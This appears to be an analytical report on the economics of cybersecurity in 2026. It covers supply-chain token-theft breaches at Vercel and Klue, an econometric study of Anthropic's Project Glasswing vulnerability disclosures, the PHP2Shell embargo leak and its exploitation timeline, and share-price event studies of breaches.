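Vercel hosts websites and applications. Its breach began at Context.ai, which made an AI office tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026), a Context.ai employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox in February 2026 and infected a machine with Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program. In March, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its cloud systems but missed the theft of its users' tokens. The attacker used one to take over the Vercel employee's Google account and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro says the breach exposed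 settings for a reportedly limited number of customer projects. Vercel hasn't disclosed how many.

Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated in its bulletin, quoted in Auxiliar AI's *Vercel security incident* (2026), citing the attacker's "operational velocity" and detailed knowledge of Vercel's systems. Such an attacker might have used AI, but could also have prepared carefully, and the known way in was a game cheat and a common password stealer. AI's documented role is that Context.ai's product was an AI tool, though a calendar app with the same permissions would have worked as well. But AI assistants are useful mainly when they can read a person's mail and documents, so companies that adopt many of them hand out more tokens that grant this access.

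Klue researches its customers' competitors and connects to the customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep sales records. On June 11–12, 2026, attackers got into Klue with an old credential it had left active, according to eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* (2026). They stole the customers' tokens and copied data from those companies' Salesforce accounts, as attackers had done in the 2025 breach of Salesloft's Drift.

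More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). They included the security firms Huntress, Recorded Future, Snyk and Tanium. The attackers mostly took business contacts, support cases and sales information. According to CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, Huntress said the attackers hadn't touched its products, infrastructure or passwords.

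Security products did help in the Klue breach. The downloads set off alerts at two security firms, Huntress and ReliaQuest, and both later notified Klue, according to Risky Bulletin's *Klue breach impacts security firms*. But the thieves worked quickly, and ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 data requests in 15 minutes, or about one a second. Anthropic had treated several operations per second as a sign of AI in the GTG-1002 case, but AI had no known role in the Klue breach, and nothing published about it suggests more than ordinary scripts.

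### What the attackers earned

Supply-chain attackers can collect far more access than they can sell. TeamPCP's self-described spokesperson, whom Australian police arrested in August, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 from the group's activities. He said he first got involved because he needed help making money from stolen GitHub credentials. He had reason to understate his earnings, and he claimed to have stopped before the LiteLLM attack. The $20,000 also excludes whatever the other members and Lapsus$ made. But even if the group had earned ten times as much from 1,000 organisations, that would be only $200 per organisation.

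By this account, TeamPCP had plenty of stolen credentials and too little time or skill to exploit them, so M was the constraint. The group also offered to buy access from people who entered its contest, which suggests it wanted to specialise in selling it. A language model that could sort half a million credentials by value would help such a group more than one that could write a better worm. The malware in the Nx attack crudely attempted something similar, with poor results.

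The Klue attackers relied on extortion. On June 16, Huntress employees received emails giving them 48 hours to contact the attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). There is no public record of any Klue customer paying, and business contact lists are of little use for blackmail.

The victims' costs were much larger than the attackers' known earnings. Aviatrix estimates that cleaning up after TeamPCP cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be at least $200,000 for each of the 1,000 victim organisations. Aviatrix sells cloud security and benefits from a high estimate, but replacing every password and key in a large company is slow and expensive. Customers buy protection according to what a breach would cost them, so an attack that earns criminals very little can still increase sales of security products.

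## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with early access

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and Anthropic gave some of them early access to Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws while almost no one else had access. If members fixed flaws before attackers found them, attacks that rely on software flaws would become more expensive again.

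Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. The other partners are Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud company AWS, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations. IBM joined on May 19. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

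Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. At the $20,000 its researchers spent searching OpenBSD for flaws, that would pay for 5,000 searches. It also gave $4 million to open-source foundations to help maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after free software. The funding for finding flaws was therefore up to 25 times the funding for the people who would have to fix many of them.

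### How Mosk measured the effect

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, provides the best evidence of what the members achieved. He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and matched them to the firms whose products they affect. The 13 firms he studied (the launch partners and IBM) disclosed far more vulnerabilities after April than before. But a plain before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from everything else that changed in those months, such as better public models.

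He therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in a group that received something and subtracts the change over the same months in a group that didn't. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. His comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned firms from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing at any stage.

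| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29 | 116 | 3.96 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157 | 193 | 1.23 times |

Dividing 3.96 by 1.23 gives 3.2, so by this simple method the firms with access grew about three times as much as the others. Microsoft and Google dominate that figure, since they made two thirds of the 13 firms' disclosures from June to September. Mosk's main estimate gives each firm's growth equal weight instead:

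log(1 + N_it) = a_i + d_t + β × access_it.

N_it is the number of vulnerabilities that firm i disclosed in month t, a_i is the firm's usual level, and d_t is whatever affected all firms that month. The variable access_it is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before that. Adding 1 to N_it keeps months with no disclosures in the calculation. The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so access was associated with a rise of about 120% in disclosures. That is about 36 more disclosures per firm per month, or roughly 470 per month across all 13 firms.

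The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Using a false launch date one year earlier produces no effect, and the result holds when any one firm is left out. But the estimate shrinks under several reasonable changes to the analysis.

| Version of the comparison | Extra growth in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | about 120% |
| Allowing for the Glasswing firms' faster growth since 2024 | about 100% |
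| Only 27 named Chinese technology firms | about 90% |
| Separating the effect of Opus 4.6, public since February | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison, April and May only | about 40% |

The fourth version matters most for the claim about Mythos Preview. Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's public models either, so the main estimate partly measures the effect of having any Claude model at all. Even the 63% probably includes some effect from public models released after April, such as Opus 4.8.

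The 40% is less damaging than it looks because it mostly reflects the short period. Compared with the Chinese firms, the gains in the first two months were modest, at roughly 27% and 68% over February. The large increases came from June onwards, when Anthropic gave access to the 150 unnamed organisations and Mosk could no longer tell which Western firms lacked it. Oracle, which wasn't a launch partner, went from about 28 disclosures a month to more than 700 between June and September, more than Microsoft or Google. It may have had access by then, or it may have used other tools.

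Anthropic chose the 13 firms from among the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams ready to run such a model and deal with the results. The study's design controls for the difference in size between them and a Chinese router maker, but it can't show what the same access would have done for a firm with two security engineers.

China's disclosure rules could also bias the result. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules forbid sharing details with most organisations abroad. These rules would bias the result only if their effect changed after April. If Beijing had quietly tightened them, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would look more effective than it was. Mosk found that Chinese vendors instead published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and that outside bodies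 published about the same share as before. He concedes that no public data could reveal flaws that China kept out of every database.

### What the firms found and how fast they fixed it

Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier number, so the firms weren't just publishing more minor flaws. They also don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This doesn't prove that the firms fixed flaws faster, because a firm that waits for a fix before reserving a number would also show a short gap.

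Palo Alto Networks disclosed about 5 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 14 a month afterwards. Flaws in security products are especially useful to attackers because these products sit at the edge of a network or run on every machine in it. CrowdStrike rarely discloses vulnerabilities, so the CVE data show almost nothing about what it gained from early access.

Before access, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month, and afterward they found 32. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have Mythos Preview, rose from 18 to 54 a month, a larger increase in number but a smaller one in proportion. The remaining flaws have no recorded finder. Mosk found that most of the outside increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. The most likely explanation is that public AI tools let more people search. If so, a good part of the 120% has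 little to do with early access.

Mosk tested whether repairs slow down when flaws become easier to find but still take people to fix. The test covered 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, reported between October 2025 and June 2026. A typical Glasswing firm took about 110 days to ship a fix before it got access. Afterwards the firms were, if anything, faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Versions of Linux that pass on these firms' fixes also kept up, with a median delay of one day.

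That is good evidence about disclosed flaws, but it doesn't cover flaws that had been found and not yet disclosed. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on May 22 that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. At 470 extra disclosures a month, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is loose, because the 10,000 come from more firms and some may be in internal systems that never get a CVE. Still, the firms had evidently found many more flaws than they had published.

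### Bug bounties

Large software firms run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. AI could replace this work, so bounties are a small test of the substitution effect. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one find in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were no more likely than the others to stop working.

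The loss per researcher is small. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code each reported, on average, about one fewer flaw every two years. Some of the decline may predate the launch, since they were already finding gradually fewer flaws in that code during 2025.

The total number of outside reports to these firms tripled, so the 57% doesn't mean that AI drove people out of the firms' code. The number of flaws credited to people already active in 2024 roughly doubled. The specialists' share still fell, as they were now competing with newcomers as well as the firms' own AI-assisted teams.

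This could make bounties more expensive for the firms that pay them. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and later changed its rewards for Android and Chrome. If Google received three times as many valid outside reports at the same average payment, it would pay more than $50 million a year. Such firms have good reason to pay less per report, especially for flaws their own models would find anyway. Researchers who moved to code whose defenders don't yet use AI will probably face the same pressure on pay once those defenders start using the models.

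### Why the exploited share fell

The result most favourable to defenders is a fall in the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication. Before access, that share was 1.4% for the Glasswing firms. After access, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change measurably, so the share may have fallen because more vulnerabilities were published.

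The sum below keeps the number of exploited flaws fixed at its earlier level and changes only the number of disclosures.

| 13 Glasswing firms together | Disclosed per month | Exploited within a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 379 | 5.4 | 1.42% |
| With 36 more disclosures per firm | 847 | 5.4 | 0.64% |
| With the average count after access | 1,502 | 5.4 | 0.36% |

Dilution alone lowers the share by 0.78 points on the smaller count and by 1.06 on the larger one. The measured fall of 0.92 lies between them, so the extra disclosures can explain the whole decline even if no attacks were prevented. Mosk reaches the same conclusion, and calls the fall suggestive because so few firms had access.

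The Chinese firms are also a weak comparison for attacks. Investigators typically notice exploitation of a Chinese product 175 days after the flaw is published, but they notice exploitation of a Glasswing firm's product on the day of publication. That left eight exploited Chinese flaws to compare with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore also compared attacks on the Glasswing firms with attacks on the 26 large Western firms, which limited him to two months after the launch. On that comparison, zero-days in Glasswing products fell by about 29%, but the 95% range runs from a fall of almost three quarters to a rise of more than four fifths. The Glasswing firms normally have about four zero-days a month, or eight in two months, and chance alone moves that total by about three in either direction.

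The narrower claim that the model found real and often serious flaws that attackers weren't yet using still holds. How much this helped depends on how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited, which nobody has measured. If they would eventually have exploited one in 200 of the 470 extra flaws a month, fixing them would prevent more than two exploited flaws a month, a noticeable gain beside the 6.5 a month that attackers exploit within three months of publication. If the true figure is one in 2,000, the gain is negligible. Any benefit would also come late, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer of 2026 before the launch.

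The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Anyone can use that code against a customer who hasn't installed the fix, and Mosk has no data on when customers install fixes. A vendor that publishes three times as many patches may have made its product safer while leaving its slowest customers with more unpatched flaws.

### Firefox and the queue for fixes

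The clearest success with Mythos Preview came from Mozilla, which isn't among the 13 firms. Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 for the Firefox 150 release and rated 180 of them high. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April.

Mozilla found more flaws with the newer model, but the share that were serious hardly changed (64% with the older model, 66% with the newer one). It is unclear how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from a bigger search, a point Epoch AI made about Mythos Preview's finds in general. Mozilla had also built the search into its existing testing system, which ran many tests in parallel, removed duplicates, tracked each bug and checked each patch. It had paid engineers to fix the flaws.

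Pesoli and colleagues argue that as finding vulnerabilities gets cheaper, the bottleneck moves to validating reports, reviewing patches and shipping them, and that the effect is worst in open source. Anthropic's figures support this. By late May, Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical and found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

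The queue has grown since. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates in total, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. If an expert needed eight hours for each of the remaining 23,000, at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost about $28 million, well under the $100 million in credits. But they would take about 100 people a full year, and maintainers would then still have to write the fixes. So the supply of people who can do the work may be a bigger obstacle than money.

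VulnCheck and Anthropic give different counts of completed fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2, out of 37,966 findings. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) said it knew of 629 patches for the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed. The difference may be patched flaws whose details Anthropic hasn't published yet. But even Anthropic's count covers only 12% of the flaws it disclosed, and VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November.

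VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, goes too far in its headline judgement that the findings are underwhelming. It traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic over seven months, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, but that count leaves out most of what the partners found in their own code. For that code, Mosk's main estimate implies more extra disclosures in one month than VulnCheck counted in seven.

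In June, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about missing details still has merit, because 81% of the findings remained unpublished in November. His claim about finding flaws is better supported than a similar claim about exploiting them would have been, because outside tests gave Mythos Preview a clear lead there.

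Anthropic says that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are true positives. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer has decided not to fix as true positives, so the rate is a poor measure of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. The results for curl are more useful. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and reviewed 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

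Curl accepted six of 25 decided reports, or 24%, close to the 20% of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports that Mozilla accepted as vulnerabilities. At one hour per report and $150 an hour, each accepted flaw would cost the project $625 in review time, for problems that barely matter. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may get better value. But the reports came through OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic launched in October, which shifts Anthropic's staffing problem to volunteer maintainers by leaving the checking to them.

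### Ordinary security teams

Companies that fix their own code have patched vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Security, a commercial code scanner that suggests fixes, to business customers. According to Anthropic, customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, though the company didn't say how many customers took part or how serious the flaws were. Anthropic said businesses were faster because they don't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Without the AI subscription, these customers might have paid a code-scanning firm for the same work.

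By August, Claude Security was running its scans on the stronger Mythos 5, SecurityWeek reported, and a person still had to approve every fix. On October 6, after about six months of early access, Anthropic ended Glasswing's separate status and moved its members into a wider programme for vetted security professionals. The programme has three levels of access, and customers on any paid plan can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

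Evidence on how many ordinary teams use such tools is thin. The survey of security chiefs mentioned earlier found that AI was their top priority for new spending, but that measures intentions more than use. Nobody has studied ordinary companies the way Mosk studied the 13 large ones. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts welcomed the wider access but saw fixing bugs as the main constraint. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

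Waiting three months to disclose a flaw is riskier if several people are finding it. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,650, more than a fifth of all published entries. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings sit in a queue, the more likely someone else is to find them first. That person could be an attacker. On November 16, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from 2027 it will publish the details of severe flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45, instead of 90. Anthropic made the change because AI makes rediscovery more likely, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Maintainers who were already asking for more time will get less, and customers who take three months to install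 a fix may still be exposed long after the details are public.

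## PHP2Shell: how fast attackers followed a patch

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw, so they only have to develop the exploit. ExploitBench gave AI models the same head start, and Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited.

The time attackers need determines how much defenders have to spend. If attackers need a month, a company can install the fix during routine maintenance. If they need a day, it has to pull engineers off other work, cut testing short and perhaps take its website offline until the fix arrives. Hurrying pays when

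q × D > E,

where q is the chance that attackers break in before the routine update, D is the damage they would do and E is the extra cost of hurrying. In an invented example, a break-in costs $2 million, a routine update $3,000 and an urgent one $15,000. E is then $12,000, and hurrying pays if q is above 0.6%. Taking the site offline for six hours before the fix comes out costs another $60,000 if the company loses $10,000 an hour. That pays only if the chance of a break-in during those six hours is above 3%.

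### The leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and every site built on WordPress. PHP2Shell is a critical flaw in PHP itself, tracked as two CVEs, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Calif found it in August 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Wiz, which belongs to Google, found it independently some weeks later using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the same OpenAI model, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web.

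Wiz's researchers say the mistakes had been in the code for decades, but that proving they could be exploited was at the limit of what people could do unaided. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) describe in *PHP2Shell* how frontier models let them build exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the models did.

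The finders kept the flaws secret while PHP's maintainers wrote the fix and close to 100 vendors prepared to ship it. Such an embargo is meant to give everyone the fix at the same time, but it is hard to keep. If each of 100 vendors has a 1% chance of leaking something, there is only a 37% chance that none of them does.

AI can make even a vague leak dangerous. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt. Lorenc was defending a controversial decision when he said this, and his company is much better at finding flaws than most criminals. Still, three teams had found the same very old flaw within about two months, which supports Anthropic's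 argument that AI makes rediscovery more likely.

Attackers may have had the information by then too. On October 17, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on one of its decoy servers, which companies set up to attract and study attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

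The news spread on October 19 and 20. One of the people responsible was a forum user who didn't know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. The cybersecurity agencies of the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

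Chainguard published its fixed version at 07:41 that morning, more than six hours early. Lorenc said other security vendors had confirmed working attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends for that reason can't last. Chainguard's early release let attackers study the fix while other vendors were still packaging it. But it can't have started the attacks. Amazon had found exploit code in circulation from about 02:00, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to its decoys to the evening before.

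### After the fix

Attempts rose quickly once the fix was public. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by October 28. A laboratory in Delft recorded more than 50,000 from over 600 addresses by October 26, and a headline in Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026) reported millions of attempts on October 22. These totals depend on how many decoys each organisation runs, and one attacker can send thousands of requests. Wiz also found tools labelled PHP2Shell that attacked something else.

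Very few attempts worked. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at Perplexity, was the first to publish proof of success, from decoys he had left unpatched. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers took control 35 times, on a set-up Karimi had deliberately made easy for them. As of the afternoon of October 26, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, apart from a claim that was withdrawn. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on October 23, but retracted this two days later.

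The first reports of real victims came that week. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on October 28 that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the Taiwan intrusion, reported a Chinese AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated environment. The two reports probably describe the same campaign. Dream said the attacker needed a second exploit to fully control the machines. Like the FortiGate break-ins, this campaign hit security products.

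A mass attack doesn't seem to have followed in November. On December 3, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria, which would have been clear if there had been thousands of victims.

### How to measure the speed of attackers

Security firms often measure attackers' speed by the time to exploit, the number of days between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation. They calculate this for a set of exploited flaws and publish the average or median. PHP2Shell shows how much the result depends on what counts as exploitation.

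| Event | Date | Days after the official fix |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on an Amazon decoy | October 17 | −4 |
| Karimi's evidence of successful attacks on decoys | October 24 | 3 |
| US government lists both flaws as exploited | October 26 | 5 |
| First success against a GreyNoise decoy | October 28 | 7 |
| Mass attack | None known | None |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) uses the first of these dates, October 17. The headline could suggest that attackers had been compromising websites since then, but nobody has shown that the attempt that day could have worked.

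The choice of flaws matters as much. A time-to-exploit figure covers only flaws that attackers used, and they use few of them. At the Glasswing firms before early access, they used only 1.4% within a month. So a median of five days would mean that half of the few flaws attackers use come under attack within five days, not that attackers exploit a typical flaw that quickly.

The median also tends to look shorter for recent flaws, because slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten flaws, after 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 40, 100, 200, 400 and 700 days, for a median of 25 days. A researcher who counts after only 30 days sees the first five and gets a median of 2 days. Compared with an older group that followed the same pattern, attackers would seem about twelve times faster even though nothing had changed.

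Zero-days can also distort the median time to exploit. If they make up more than half of the sample, the median is zero or negative, however long attackers take to exploit the other vulnerabilities. An average avoids this, but a few extreme cases can change it a lot. Mandiant put the average at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023, but it excluded 15 outliers from the 2023 figure. With those included, the 2023 average was 47 days.

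Detection also affects the figures. Mosk's data showed much slower detection for Chinese products than for those of the Glasswing firms. Attackers may well prefer American software, but a gap that large probably also reflects differences in monitoring. More decoys, and more companies competing to report the first attack, would shorten the measured time even if attackers worked at the same speed.

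Attackers can still move quickly. Attacks on CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, began within 36 hours of its disclosure in April 2026. LiteLLM's servers hold valuable keys, so attackers have a good reason to hurry.

A company needs to know how many machines are still vulnerable when a working attack arrives. The table below compares two speeds of patching. About half of the organisations exposed to PHP2Shell had dealt with it after a week. Companies typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to the Moody's figure in the last section. The table assumes that the same fraction of the still-exposed organisations fix the flaw each day, so the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h), where h is the number of days it takes half of them to fix it.

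| Working attack arrives after | Still exposed if half fix it in a week | Still exposed if half fix it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 86% | 99% |
| 1 week | 50% | 95% |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 90% |

Even the unusually fast response to PHP2Shell would have left most organisations exposed to an attack that works within 36 hours. The actual figures for later weeks are probably worse than those in the table, because organisations that haven't acted after a week tend to be slow.

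### Why the mass attack didn't come

One explanation is that defenders acted in time. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet fell by about 67% within days of the disclosure, and the number of affected organisations by about 48%. An organisation counted as affected if it had at least one such machine, so some had probably fixed most of their machines but missed a few.

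PHP 7.3 and older versions got no official fix, but their share of vulnerable machines fell from 8.3% to 5.7% in five days. If that covers the same period as the 67% fall, the number of vulnerable machines running these versions dropped by about three quarters, so their owners must have upgraded them, switched them off or cut them off from the internet instead of patching. Changes in what Wiz could scan may account for part of these falls.

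Security and hosting firms did some of the defensive work for their customers. Before the fix came out, Cloudflare, Akamai, AWS and Fastly had prepared protections for customers who couldn't install it immediately. The hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network by October 22.

The other explanation is that working attacks were hard to build. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, concluded in the second week that none of the publicly available exploits worked and that defenders had been lucky. Wiz saw two versions of one public attack tool, and both failed in every attempt it captured. Tsai cites the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack worked on test machines but that requests from other visitors easily disrupted it on real servers.

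The decoys help to separate the two explanations. Their owners had left some of them vulnerable on purpose, so patching can't explain why attacks on those machines failed. GreyNoise confirmed two successes among 209,276 attempts, both from the same address. The total probably includes attempts on decoys that couldn't be broken into, which would make the success rate on vulnerable decoys higher than one in 100,000. But with a reliable exploit in the first week, attackers would have succeeded far more often, and half of the exposed organisations would still have been open to it.

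The difficulty of the exploit probably prevented a mass attack in the first week, and patching mattered more later, when better exploits would have worked on fewer servers. But Calif, Wiz and the security firm Trail of Bits all had working exploits that they didn't publish. Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, said the firm's exploit worked on standard servers under load. Publishing such an exploit on October 21 could have changed the outcome.

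This case is a useful check on the laboratory costs. Attackers had the fix, public exploit code and AI models, and most still failed for at least a week. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, AI-assisted researchers needed two weeks to turn an older bug into working exploits. Criminals who had to rely on open models may not have had a good enough one, since even Mythos Preview failed to fully exploit more than half of the flaws on ExploitBench. If so, the next flaw of this kind could be much more dangerous, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

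In hindsight, taking websites offline for a few hours on October 21 probably cost more than it saved, since no attack on a real server is known from that day. Installing the fix quickly is much easier to justify, because it is worthwhile even if the chance of a break-in is small, and on October 21 nobody outside a few firms knew how hard the exploit would be to build. The fix was free, so the extra spending was mostly on engineers' time. Security firms can sell scans that find vulnerable machines and filters that protect them until the update. But OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme for defenders with few resources, so security firms will have to compete with AI companies for some of that work.

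## What share-price studies of breaches find

A company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know what a breach would cost it, which can be far more than the attacker earns. For over twenty years, economists have estimated that cost from the fall in the victim's share price. More breaches should lead companies to buy more protection if each one causes shareholders large losses, but shareholders have less reason to push for it if share prices barely move.

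### The early studies

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) were the first to apply an event study to cyberattacks, using newspaper-reported breaches at listed US companies. Across all the breaches, they found only limited evidence that share prices fell. The fall was highly statistically significant when outsiders had reached confidential data, but other breaches had no significant effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited the paper in its 2023 rule on disclosing cyber incidents, according to the University of North Dakota's *Dr. Kate Campbell's 2003 paper in the Journal of Computer Security* (2023).

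*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached firms lost 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion on average, within two days of the announcement. Companies that developed security products gained 1.36% over the same period.

That gain is good historical evidence for the demand effect, but its size is hard to interpret. The paper puts the average gain at $1.06 billion, which implies a market value of about $78 billion, very large for a specialist security firm of the time. The group probably included big diversified companies, or the figure covers all the developers together. The developers' shares also tend to move together, which weakens the evidence. None of the later studies below repeated this part of the work.

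Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), who had also worked on the 2003 paper, studied a longer period and found a significant fall in share prices, but the fall was much smaller for breaches after September 2001. They suggested that firms had become better at recovering and that customers had become less likely to leave. They found the largest losses after attacks on availability, which stop systems from working, whereas the 2003 paper had found them after breaches of confidential data.

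### Larger samples and smaller losses

*The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2021) reviews several studies that found little or no loss in share price. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) measured an average loss of under 0.3% across 827 disclosures at 417 US companies. They compared each breached company with similar companies instead of a stock index. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007) made the same kind of comparison and found no significant loss. If investors decide that the similar companies are vulnerable too, those companies' shares may also fall, which would hide part of the loss.

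Ford and colleagues' own sample covered 45 breaches at European listed companies between 2017 and 2019. They excluded the currency dealer Travelex, whose shares fell 75% in three days. Travelex later went into administration and blamed both the attack and the pandemic. The other 44 companies' shares did about 0.1% better than predicted, on average, over the three days from the announcement. Including Travelex would turn that into an average loss of about 1.6%. Excluding such an extreme case is normal statistical practice, but companies buy security partly to avoid losses like Travelex's.

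*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) has the largest recent sample, with 776 incidents at US-listed firms from 2012 to 2022.

| Days measured | Average abnormal return | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −0.15% | −2.16 |
| 3 days around it | −0.30% | −2.22 |
| 11 days around it | −0.39% | −1.52 |
| 21 days around it | −0.19% | −0.57 |

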